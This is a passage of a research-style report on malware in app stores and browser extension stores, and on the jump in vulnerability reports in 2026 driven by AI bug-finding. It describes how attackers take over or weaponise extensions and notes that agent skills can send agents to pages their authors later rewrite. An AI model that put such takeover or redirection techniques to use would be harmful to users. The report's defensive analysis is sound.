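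Google's figure for all devices in 2018 was 0.45%, about a fortieth of the figure from Kotzias and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted. Kotzias and colleagues included aggressive advertising software and other nuisances, although 11.2% of devices encountered something they classed as malware. They also counted unwanted software that appeared at any point in the four months, whereas Google's scans recorded what was installed at the time. The Kotzias sample came from customers of one security company, who may not be typical.

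The team could often trace unwanted apps to their source because the phones recorded which app had installed another. Play supplied 87% of all installs and 67% of unwanted installs. Of the distinct app files people installed from Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app stores and 3.8% from web browsers.

Those percentages appear to count each file once, however many phones installed it. The difference between Play and other stores is smaller when measured by installs. Play's share of unwanted installs was 0.77 times its share of all installs, and the ratio for other stores was 1.8. An install from another store was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play, compared with five times for files.

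Store review can't stop software that manufacturers and phone companies put on devices before sale, and some of the riskiest installs came from this software. It accounted for 0.4% of installs but 6% of unwanted ones, so an install from it was roughly 20 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play.

### How far review explains the low rates

The best evidence that a store's own practices matter comes from comparing Android stores, which serve apps for the same operating system. Kotzias and colleagues found that 0.7% of files from Amazon's store were unwanted, compared with 10.5% from the Iranian store Bazaar and 11.7% from Huawei's. This comparison can't isolate the effect of review before publication, because a store that reviews apps carefully may also remove bad ones quickly, and its users may live in countries where attackers are less active. The 2011 survey also suggests that a store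 can keep its share of known malware low without such review.

Review also pushes attackers elsewhere. Someone who expects Google to reject an app can offer it through an unofficial store, which lowers the rate of harmful apps on Google Play but doesn't protect people who use both stores. Google says attackers turned to phone manufacturers' suppliers as Android became harder to break into. One malware family, Chamois, reached more than 199 million installs, partly because it came pre-installed.

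Limits built into the phone also account for some of the improvement. Android runs each app in a sandbox, which keeps it from freely reaching other apps' data, and requires permission for actions such as sending texts. Of Zhou and Jiang's samples from 2010 and 2011, 37% contained exploits for breaking out of these limits. Later versions of Android blocked many such exploits. In 2018, 0.65% of devices running Android 5 had a harmful app, compared with 0.18% of those running Android 9, although both could use the same store. Some of that difference may be because newer phones have had less time to pick up harmful apps.

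A forecaster who applies Play's rates to an agent store assumes protections that OpenClaw, for example, leaves optional. A skill's behavior can also change after approval, the problem behind Apple's 59,000 removals, because the skill can send the agent to a web page that its author later rewrites.

The companies that publish these figures have something to gain from them. Google (2025) reported over 50 times more malware from internet downloads than from Play when it announced that Android would require developers everywhere to verify their identity. Its 2018 install rates give a ratio of 23, or 47 if click fraud is excluded, so the choice of definition can double the apparent benefit of its store. Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) objected that millions of people had encountered malware through Play. Kotzias and colleagues' data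 support that objection, because Play was the largest source of unwanted installs even though it was safer than most alternatives. Two of those three researchers worked for NortonLifeLock, which sells antivirus software and benefits if phones look unsafe.

Apple's figures are harder to test. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps still occasionally get past Apple's reviewers. Developers appealed 26,305 removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 of the apps (1.6%). Apple says most of the appealed removals involved illegality or fraud, but it was ruling on appeals against its own decisions.

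## Browser extension stores: how long harmful extensions stay available

Chrome-Stats, an independent service, has copied the Chrome Web Store's listings every day since July 2020 and keeps those that Google later deletes. Researchers can therefore look up when a developer last updated a harmful extension and when it disappeared. The yearly counts that Apple and Google publish for their app stores show how many apps they block or remove, but not how long harmful apps stay available.

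### Permissions and silent updates

An extension is a small program that runs inside the browser, for example to block advertisements or check spelling. Its developer lists the permissions it needs in a file called the manifest. Some permissions cover browser functions such as cookies and downloads, and others name the websites where the extension may act. An extension with permission to act on every site can read a password as the user types it.

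*Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) examined 48,332 Chrome extensions and found that at least a quarter asked to run scripts on every unencrypted web page. The harmful ones requested much the same permissions as the rest. In a later sample, *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that harmful extensions requested access to a median of four browser functions, compared with one for ordinary extensions. But the median was also four for honest extensions with known flaws, so a long list of permissions doesn't show that an extension is malicious.

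Chrome shows users the main permissions when they install an extension, and asks again if an update needs more. Other updates install silently, so an attacker who takes over an extension with broad permissions needs no new approval.

Attackers can take control of an extension by buying it. Kapravelos and colleagues already knew of criminals doing this in 2014. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, cite The Great Suspender, a popular tool that put idle tabs to sleep, which turned harmful after its developer sold it. Attackers can also steal a developer's account, as in the npm takeovers. In December 2024, attackers used a phishing email to get into the store account of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, and published a harmful version of its extension. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) cites a news report that attackers hijacked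 35 Chrome extensions.

An attacker can also publish their own harmless extension and make it harmful in a later update. According to Seetharam and colleagues, the first two versions of "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant" contained no harmful code. Version 3.0.1 contacted the attacker's server while still passing users' questions to the real DeepSeek, so the extension kept working. The attacker had scrambled the 8,000-line main script again, so a reviewer comparing it with the previous version would have found changes almost everywhere.

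Google's newest extension format, Manifest V3, bans code that an extension downloads after installation. Attackers must now put their code in a version that Google can review, but they can still change what happens on their own servers. For example, a fake "Perplexity Search" extension contained little more than a search address. It sent each question to its operator's server, which then forwarded the user to the real Perplexity.

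### From arrivals to the number present

The number of harmful extensions in a store depends on how fast they arrive and how long they stay:

harmful items present = harmful items arriving per week × average weeks until removal

If attackers publish 30 harmful extensions each week and each stays available for ten weeks, the store contains 300 at any time. If the store removes each one after a week, it contains 30, even though attackers publish just as many.

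This is an example of Little's law, from the mathematics of queues. Over a year, 1,560 harmful extensions arrive and stay in the store for an average of ten weeks each, for a total of 15,600 extension-weeks. Dividing by 52 weeks gives an average of 300 harmful extensions in the store at any time. The result depends only on the average stay, not on how much individual stays vary.

The formula assumes that arrivals and stays have been steady for a while, so it fails for a new store. If a store receives 30 harmful extensions a week and hasn't removed any, it contains 120 four weeks after opening, not the 300 that the formula gives.

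It also fails when arrivals grow quickly. Suppose every harmful extension stays exactly ten weeks, and arrivals have doubled over the past ten weeks to 30 a week. The ones now in the store arrived when the weekly rate was lower. If arrivals grow at a continuous rate g per week, the correct number is

present = a(1 − e^(−gW)) / g

where a is the current number of arrivals per week and W is the stay in weeks. Here g is 0.069, which gives 216, so the simple formula overstates the number by 39%. Outsiders usually see removals instead of arrivals, and this causes the opposite error. The extensions leaving today arrived ten weeks ago at 15 a week, and multiplying 15 by ten gives only 150.

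### Twenty-five minutes or 380 days

Two studies of Chrome's store differ widely on how long harmful extensions last. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), written by Google staff, reports that Google detected 9,523 harmful extensions in three years, nearly 10% of everything developers submitted. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of creation. Hsu and colleagues studied 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023, and found an average of 380 days between the last update and removal.

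Differences in measurement could explain the whole gap between the two figures, though Google may also have become slower. The 25-minute figure is a median that includes extensions Google caught almost immediately. Chrome-Stats checks the store once a day, so it misses most extensions that last only minutes. The 380-day figure is a mean, which a few very long stays can raise substantially.

If a store removes 99 of 100 harmful extensions after 25 minutes and the last after three years, the median stay is 25 minutes but the mean is 11 days. The last extension accounts for more than 99% of the total time that harmful extensions spend in the store. Google's experience was similar. Fewer than 100 of 9,523 harmful extensions escaped immediate detection, but those infected over 50 million users. The mean is therefore more useful than the median for estimating harm.

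The stock formula, applied to the later data, gives a rough estimate of 3,800 harmful extensions available to install at any one time. Google removed about 71 a week, and a stay of 380 days is about 54 weeks. The estimate is about 3% of the store, which shrank from 157,000 extensions to 124,000 during most of this period.

Removals were uneven, though. Hsu and colleagues found a group of 863 extensions with matching code, mostly new-tab wallpapers, and Google removed almost all of them in the first five days of October 2020. One developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware.

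The 380-day figure is also uncertain. Hsu and colleagues call it a lower bound because an extension may already have been harmful before its last update. But some older extensions could load code from an outside server and turn harmful without an update, which would make the figure too high. TeleApp, for example, disappeared in June 2022, eight and a half years after its last update, and may have been harmless for much of that time.

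The same study estimates that these extensions had 280 million users, counting each person once for every harmful extension they had. User ratings were of little use as a warning. About half of the harmful extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of almost five out of five, the same as ordinary extensions.

### Flaws in honest extensions

Flaws can stay available even longer than malware, because a store may leave a flawed extension listed while it waits for the developer to fix it. In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012), Carlini, Felt and Wagner reviewed the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 randomly chosen ones from June 2011, 18 months after Google opened its extension gallery. They tested each extension, read its code and built a working attack for every flaw they reported.

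The review found 70 flaws in 40 extensions. These were 22 of the 50 popular extensions and 18 of the 50 chosen at random, so the popular ones were no safer, perhaps because they do more complicated things. The random sample suggests that about 36% of the store's extensions had a flaw that experts could find, although with a sample this small the true share could be between 24% and 50%.

Carlini and colleagues contacted 32 developers, and 19 had fixed their extensions by February 2012. Several developers had meanwhile introduced new flaws.

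Hsu and colleagues followed 184 flawed extensions that an automated tool had identified in March 2021. By February 2023, 68 had left the store and 38 had received an update, which may not have fixed the flaw. The other 78, or 42%, were still available in the same flawed version. The tool looked only for flaws in how extensions exchange messages with web pages, so the 184 should not be taken as an estimate of all the flaws in the store. Carlini and colleagues examined just 100 extensions by hand and found more than a fifth as many flawed ones as the tool did.

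### The record by store age

The ages in the table below start from the opening of Chrome's gallery in December 2009, although *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) dates the store's launch to 2011. Google's count of harmful extensions starts around 2012, so it can't show how soon after launch attackers arrived.

Outsiders prompted several of the later removals. Naked Security's *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip-off* describes one in February 2020. In July 2026 researchers persuaded Google and Microsoft to remove ModHeader, a trusted extension that was sending the domains its users visited to an outside server, according to Fadilpašić's *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (2026). A month later the security company Socket reported extensions that stole passwords and emptied cryptocurrency wallets, according to Zanki's *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions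 Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (2026). TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) gives the number of users affected.

The largest campaign of 2026 redirected people's searches through its operators' servers to make money (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*). That June, Microsoft also removed malicious extensions from its Edge store (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions*).

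| Date of discovery or removal | What happened | Reported reach | Age of Chrome's store | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2012–2015 | Google detects 9,523 harmful extensions | over 50 million users | 2–5 years | Jagpal and colleagues |
| February 2020 | Google removes over 500 extensions | millions of users | 10 years | Naked Security |
| December 2024 | Attackers take over Cyberhaven's extension and others | 35 extensions | 15 years | *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* |
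| 2025 | Koi Security and Malwarebytes disclose a spyware campaign | millions of Chrome and Edge users | 15 years | Seetharam and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Microsoft removes 119 Edge extensions | 2.6 million downloads since 2021 | 16 years | Hale |
| July 2026 | Google and Microsoft remove ModHeader | 1.6 million installs | 16 years | Fadilpašić |
| August 2026 | Socket reports 19 extensions that steal passwords and cryptocurrency | 80,000 users | 16 years | TechSpot |
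| October 2026 | Researchers report 319 search-hijacking extensions | 13.4 million installs | 16 years | Ofonagoro |

An extension's reach is a poor guide to the harm it does. The wallet-stealing extensions had under 1% of the reach of the search-hijacking ones, but a victim can lose far more from an emptied wallet than from a redirected search. The figures also mix installs, downloads and users. Tom's Guide's *Over 300 Chrome extensions found hijacking searches of 13.4 million users* counts the October installs as users, although one person may have installed several of the extensions.

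Seetharam and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks studied extensions that advertise AI. They collected 5,551 extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, and found 154 harmful ones (2.8%) that nobody had reported. Many of the 154 had little to do with AI. The paper lists 30 harmful extensions with AI themes, but the team found only 12 of them itself, and the rest came from earlier public reports. The team also traced two campaigns of at least 68 and 75 extensions. If all of those were among the 154, the two campaigns account for 93% of the harmful extensions the team found.

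Some of the labels are also debatable. The team classed Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users, as harmful because it sent the text of emails to its own server, but a legitimate assistant that summarises email would often have to do the same.

### Why discovery takes so long

The dates in the table are mostly dates of discovery. Microsoft's count of downloads for its 119 extensions goes back to 2021, so anyone who counted harmful Edge extensions in 2022 would have missed those already in the store. Any recent count has this problem, because it includes only the harmful extensions that someone has already found.

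A harmful extension often does what it advertises, so users have no reason to complain. It may also wait until the user visits a particular page before it does any harm. To trigger such extensions, Kapravelos and colleagues built web pages that supplied whatever an extension looked for, such as a password box, and watched what it did. They labelled 130 extensions malicious and 4,712 suspicious, often because the suspicious ones loaded remote scripts that could change at any time. The harmful share of their sample could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%.

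Automated detectors also perform poorly on new extensions. For *It's not Easy* (2025), Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues trained three detectors on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malicious and 63,598 that they presumed harmless. The detectors were about 98% accurate on extensions held back from training, although a program that called everything harmless would have scored 90%. When tested on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023, the detectors flagged more than 1,000. The team checked about a fifth of these by hand and confirmed that 68, with over 13 million users combined, were malicious.

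Rosenzweig and colleagues attribute the poor result to concept drift, in which extensions change over time and old examples become a worse guide to new ones. They confirmed this by testing how the detectors would have performed over four years. The rarity of harmful extensions also contributes, because even at the laboratory false-alarm rate of just under 2%, the detectors would have wrongly flagged up to 700 of the 35,462 extensions. VirusTotal, which ClawHub also uses, did poorly even on extensions that Google had already removed.

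Companies outside the store can sometimes detect harmful extensions that the store misses. Working at Facebook, DeKoven, Savage and colleagues identified more than 1,700 in six weeks, or about 280 a week (*Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*). Google had averaged 61 a week in its three-year study. The Facebook team counted each distinct piece of code separately, so its total may include many variants of the same extension.

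### Correcting recent counts

A forecaster can correct for late discovery by grouping harmful extensions by publication date and estimating what share of each group someone should have found by now. If G(u) is the share found by age u, then

estimated total = number found so far / G(u)

The table below assumes that attackers publish 100 harmful extensions every month, that each undiscovered one has the same chance of being found each day, and that discovery takes 380 days on average.

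| Time since publication | Found so far, out of 100 | Multiply the count by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 13 |
| 3 months | 21 | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 38 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 62 | 1.6 |
| 24 months | 85 | 1.2 |

Without the correction, harmful publishing appears to have fallen by about 90% in two years, when it hasn't changed at all. But the correction is unreliable for the newest groups. Chance alone could easily change the 8 to 5 or 11, and multiplying by 13 would then give an estimate of 65 or 143 instead of 104. Leaving out the latest months is safer. Rosenzweig and colleagues similarly did not assume that an extension was harmless if it had been updated in the previous ten and a half months.

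Discovery times probably don't follow such a neat curve, since many harmful extensions last minutes and others last years. Insurers have the same problem with claims that arrive late, and they use ratios from older groups of claims instead of a formula. Suppose a store found 20 harmful extensions from one month's releases within three months, and 60 within a year. If it finds 30 from a later month's releases within three months, the same ratio gives an estimate of about 90 within a year.

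This works only if the store keeps finding harmful extensions at the same pace. A purge like the one in October 2020 or a better scanner would distort the ratios. For an extension that turned harmful after a sale or a stolen password, the forecaster should measure time from the release of the harmful version.

No ratio can account for harmful extensions that nobody ever finds. Estimating their number requires examining a random sample of current listings by hand, as Carlini and colleagues did for flaws. The 2023 search supports only a rough estimate. If the flagged extensions that Rosenzweig and colleagues didn't check were malicious at the same rate as those they checked, about 340 of the 35,462 extensions, or 1%, were malicious.

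A new store has no older groups from which to calculate the ratios, and its own removal times are misleadingly short, because any harmful extension it removes in its first six months has been available for less than six months. If discovery times match those assumed in the table and harmful extensions arrive at a steady rate, the store would have found only 21% of them by the end of those six months, after an average of 56 days each. A forecaster who used 56 days as the typical stay would underestimate it by a factor of nearly seven.

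## How AI bug-finding overtook the vulnerability forecasts for 2026

Corrections for late discovery work only if flaws are found at a steady rate, and in 2026 that rate changed across the software industry. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set built from the CVE list, contains 47,801 flaws published in 2025 and 109,348 published in 2026 up to 5 December. The monthly count rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. Forecasters' central estimates were much too low, even though they had more than two decades of CVE counts to work from, far more than anyone will have for a new agent platform.

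### A forecast built on past counts

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of more than 830 security teams in 113 countries, forecasts the number of new CVE entries each year so that companies can plan how many people they need to handle them. On 11 February, it forecast a median of 59,427 entries for 2026, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673 (FIRST, 2026).

FIRST extrapolates from past records in the National Vulnerability Database and at MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list. The model allows for a change in publishing habits in 2017 and 2018, and FIRST tuned it to give a realistic range instead of the most accurate single number. In describing the method, FIRST does not mention any measure of how much effort goes into finding vulnerabilities. Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, told Computer Weekly (*CVE volumes may plausibly reach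 100,000 this year*, 2026) that the forecast was mostly statistics, although discussion of new technologies had made the team more comfortable publishing it.

FIRST had a reason to widen its range, because the 2025 count had nearly exceeded its forecast. BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025) gives the forecast as 41,000 to 50,000 entries, and FIRST then counted 49,972.

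Both ends of FIRST's 90% range for 2026 are a factor of 1.98 from the median, as they would be in a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the total follows a bell curve. If the forecast has that shape, it implied about a one-in-three chance that the 2026 total would stay below 50,000, although the press release says without qualification that the total will pass that mark. It also implied a 5% chance of a total above 117,673. Leverett put the chance of exceeding 118,000 at 10%, which is consistent with a 90% range only if there was no chance of a total below 30,012.

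### Scoring the forecasts

Jerry Gamblin, who publishes CVE statistics, raised the 2026 forecast to 65,632 CVEs in May. FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). In September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 67,000 entries so far that year, and experts projected 96,000 for the full year (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

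The last column of this table uses Epoch AI's monthly totals and assumes a steady pace within each month.

| Forecast for 2026 | Made in | Total | When the count passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST's monthly forecasts, added up | February | 43,757 | late July |
| FIRST's median | February | 59,427 | early September |
| Gamblin's revision | May | 65,632 | mid-September |
| FIRST's revision | June | about 66,000 | mid-September |
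| Experts' projection | September | 96,000 | mid-November |
| FIRST's upper limit | February | 117,673 | on course for mid to late December |

At November's pace, the year's total will reach about 124,000 entries, roughly twice FIRST's median forecast and slightly above the forecast's upper limit. FIRST's own count may pass that limit sooner, because it included 2,171 more entries for 2025 than Epoch AI's did.

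Other counts differ too. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. VulnCheck had published a count of 93,450 only four days before the 100,222 figure. Four days at November's pace would add only about 2,300 entries, so the company probably used a different counting method for each figure.

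FIRST's range was right for more than eleven months, but it was very wide, allowing for anything from a 40% fall to a 135% rise on FIRST's 2025 count. Epoch AI's totals had grown by between 15% and 40% in each of the previous five years, so a range that wide would have been right in an ordinary year even without careful forecasting. It was also hard to plan with, since a company that hired enough analysts for 118,000 flaws would be overstaffed if only 30,000 arrived.

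A wide range is still better than a narrow one that misses by more. One common scoring rule for a 90% range adds its width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed it, so lower scores are better. If the year ends at 124,000, FIRST's range will score about 214,000. A range of 10% either side of the same median, about as narrow as the one for 2025, would score nearly 1.2 million. FIRST had also warned that 70,000 to 100,000 entries were "entirely possible", so a company that planned for the high end, instead of budgeting only for the median, had a contingency plan ready by September.

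### The other baseline

By the end of April, the number of CVE entries was either far above FIRST's forecast or close to it, depending on the baseline. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 entries in the first four months and reported that this was 46.3% above the forecast. That percentage is based on FIRST's monthly forecasts, which add up to 13,873 for those months and 43,757 for the year. The count was only 2% above 19,809, which is a third of FIRST's median forecast for the full year.

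The monthly figures probably came from a separate model, because they add up to less than the 2025 total. Monthly medians can add up to less than a yearly median when large overshoots are more likely than large undershoots, but that is unlikely to explain a 26% shortfall.

Salivio's report on the June revision mixes the two baselines by giving the 46.3% overshoot alongside the February median of 59,427. A total 46.3% above that median would be about 87,000, not 66,000.

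Gamblin's own revision used exponential smoothing, which gives recent counts the most weight. It predicted 5,593 entries for November, less than a third of the number that appeared. Gamblin had warned that the method assumes publishing habits stay the same.

### How much of the rise is bookkeeping

Until April, changes in who assigns CVE numbers could account for the whole increase. Gamblin compared January to April with the same months of 2025:

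| Numbering authority | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub and VulnCheck together added 4,339 entries, almost the same as the net rise of 4,323 in Epoch AI's totals. GitHub had enlarged its team and was giving CVE numbers to older advisories that lacked them, while VulnCheck was numbering flaws that no other authority had claimed. The match doesn't prove that the entire rise came from changes in record-keeping, because some of these entries would have appeared under another authority's name in earlier years and some may describe new discoveries. One authority's numbers can mislead, since Patchstack's fell even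 though WPVulnerability's count of WordPress plugin flaws rose in 2026.

A numbering authority's policy can also inflate the CVE total. The Linux kernel's developers have assigned their own CVE numbers since February 2024, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". Jericho (2026) notes in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* that the developers know some of their entries aren't real vulnerabilities, and that they were the third-largest source in 2025. But their policy was already in force that year, and they contributed only 218 of the extra entries in early 2026.

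Assigning new numbers to old flaws explains much less of the increase from May onwards. Epoch AI's totals for May to November rose from 26,428 in 2025 to 85,793 in 2026, an increase of 59,365. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck to publish 10,800 entries between them from May to December. Even if all of these were old flaws, they would account for 18% of the increase. The two organisations may have published more than Gamblin expected, but GitHub's stock of old advisories is limited.

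*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) provides separate evidence because it counts GitHub's advisories instead of CVE numbers. It found 10,492 advisories for 2026 that GitHub staff had reviewed by 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. Giving an old advisory a CVE number doesn't create another advisory, so GitHub's renumbering can't explain this rise. A single project can't explain it either, since the largest contributor, OpenClaw, accounted for only 629 advisories.

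Part of the increase may still reflect a change in how projects report flaws. About 80% of recent advisories in the study's comparison group came through projects' own advisory pages on GitHub, up from 44% of those published between July 2022 and August 2025. Some maintainers may now publish flaws they would once have fixed without announcing them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also attributes a change in the pace of discovery to AI. Google's monthly count of disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Greig reported, while Epoch AI's nearly tripled. Many of the disclosures in Google's data came from a handful of suppliers, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, so the rise was less evenly spread than in GitHub's advisories.

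In Epoch AI's data, 50% of the 2026 entries have a high or critical severity score, up from 41% in 2025. That share should have fallen if organisations had mainly been numbering minor bugs. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI uses the numbering authority's own score where there is one, and authorities score differently. Severe flaws also don't always lead to attacks. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4%.

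### Anthropic's 442 flaws and AI's share

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told The Register that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", as Cornelißen reported. In the same week, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credited Anthropic with only 442 CVE entries, about 0.5% of the year's total. Under the Glasswing programme, Anthropic has given selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model since 7 April so they can find flaws in important software.

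Both statements can be true, because Anthropic is only one of several AI companies and most of its model's findings don't appear in that count. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the findings Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model on its own products and quietly fixes what it finds, Anthropic gets no public credit. OpenAI started a similar programme on 7 May. Many other researchers use AI tools without belonging to either programme, and CVE entries don't have to list the tool used.

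Gamblin's estimate that AI found less than 1% of the flaws published up to April has the same weakness. It seems to rest largely on credited discoveries, including 40 that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's researchers.

Subtraction gives a rough idea of how large AI's contribution could be. If the May to November count had grown by 20%, as the yearly total did in 2025, it would have been about 32,000. Adding Gamblin's entire 10,800 for GitHub and VulnCheck brings it to about 43,000. That leaves another 43,000 entries, half of everything published in those months, unexplained. AI-assisted searching is the most likely main cause, since the count began to climb steeply just after Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at finding flaws. But the remainder also includes any new flaws in AI-written code, which Computer Weekly suggests had already affected the 2025 total. Bressers'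 "majority" is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured it.

Anthropic also has a large backlog. On 2 November, its public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. If each of the 30,617 non-public findings became a CVE entry, they would equal nearly two months of new entries at November's record pace.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are correct. Some of the gap may be because a maintainer can agree that a bug is real without accepting that it threatens security. Curl is also just one project. VulnCheck calls the low number of fixes a "staggering failure", but Cornelißen argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism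 is based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

### What AI changed about the cost of searching

Finders have long looked for flaws in two main ways. A skilled person can read the code and work out where the programmer's assumptions fail, which is slow. The other way is fuzzing, in which a computer runs the program on millions of altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Fuzzing takes little human effort, but it is poor at finding flaws that need a very particular input or don't cause a visible failure.

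A language model can read code somewhat as a person does, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Each copy can also test possible bugs before a person sees them. This shifts much of the work from searching for bugs to checking them. Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its ledger between 8 September and 2 November, about 215 a day, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

Mozilla's Firefox is the best documented case. According to Gamblin, Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and a newer model then found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla assigned 176 CVE numbers to all its products from January to April, so several of these bugs may have shared a number or received none. The CVE count may therefore understate what AI found in Firefox, whereas the Linux kernel's policy has the opposite effect.

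Earlier fuzzing research gives a reason to expect diminishing returns. In experiments on nearly 300 open-source programs, Böhme and Falk (2020) found that doubling the number of machines roughly halves the time needed to find the same flaws, but that finding a fixed number of additional flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

The reason is that some flaws are much harder to hit than others. If flaw i has a chance p(i) of turning up in any one test, the expected number found after n tests is

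S(n) = the sum over all flaws of 1 − (1 − p(i))^n

Suppose a program has ten flaws that each turn up about once in a million tests, ten more that turn up once in two million, another ten once in four million, and so on. Each doubling of the number of tests then uncovers about ten more flaws, so finding 100 more takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as many tests. If tests became 100 times cheaper, the same budget would buy 100 times as many, which is between six and seven doublings and enough to find about 66 more flaws. After that, each new flaw would again cost more to find than the last.

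This is Anderson's logarithmic curve with tests in place of time. It implies that a company searching one program would have to double its total number of tests every month to keep finding flaws at the same rate. Running the old kind of test on more computers is therefore unlikely to explain a count that triples in seven months.

AI bug-finders can avoid this difficulty in two ways. The first is to move to programs that nobody has searched thoroughly, as bounty hunters did with WordPress plugins. The broad rise in GitHub's advisories fits this. The second is to read the code, which may make a flaw obvious even if random inputs would hit it only once in a trillion tests. The bugs found in Firefox are better evidence for the second way, since Mozilla and outside researchers had already searched it for many years.

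### A higher ceiling or a faster approach

AI can help bug finders reach known kinds of flaw sooner, so discoveries approach the ceiling faster. It can also reveal flaws that nobody could previously have found with reasonable effort. This raises the ceiling that a discovery model would estimate, even though the number of flaws in existing code hasn't changed.

Suppose a piece of software has 1,000 findable flaws, and its developers add 100 more at the end of each year. Finders discover 10% of these flaws each year, so they report 100 a year and the total stays the same. The table shows how many flaws finders report after AI arrives if AI raises the share found to 50%, makes five times as many flaws findable in both old and new code, or does both.

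| Year after AI arrives | Faster search | Higher ceiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 300 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 150 | 500 | 750 |
| 5 | 125 | 500 | 625 |

If AI only speeds up the search, reports jump fivefold to 500 a year, then fall back towards 100 as finders use up the stock of old bugs. If it only raises the ceiling, reports also jump to 500 but stay there. The first year looks the same either way, so a forecaster can't tell from the 2026 total which is happening.

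Some developers hope the surge in reports is temporary and comes from clearing a long backlog of bugs. On the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, agreed with another reader's suspicion that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them. Vulnerability counts would also have to fall steeply to match FIRST's February median forecast of 51,018 for 2027, but FIRST made that forecast before the surge.

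The Firefox results suggest that the maximum number of bugs AI can find has risen too. A newer model found 12 times as many bugs in the browser as its predecessors had found shortly before. If the first search had found nearly everything AI could find, the second should have found fewer. However, Anthropic may have spent much more computing time on the second search, which would explain some of the difference.

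Duplicate reports are another test of whether the supply of flaws is running out, because finders should then report the same flaws more often. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November. The later figure is only 4.4% of its findings, which suggests that many flaws remain, but the share is probably higher among findings that someone has checked. The jump may also mean that Anthropic had only just begun to label duplicates.

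The rise in CVE entries slowed in the autumn. Entries per day grew by 26% from August to September, 10% the next month and 5% the month after. Finders probably still had many flaws to report, given the size of Anthropic's backlog, but the people who check reports were short of time. On 26 October, the curl project stopped taking low- and medium-severity reports in private and asked finders to post them publicly, so that more people could help assess and fix them.

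## Flaws found in agent software since launch

Within weeks of the project becoming famous, OpenClaw's maintainers didn't have enough people to check security reports. OpenClaw wrote on its blog that treating each advisory as a special event was annoying five times a year and unworkable fifteen times a day. OpenClaw is also the best agent platform for testing a forecast, because several research teams counted its advisories at different dates.

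### OpenClaw's record to May

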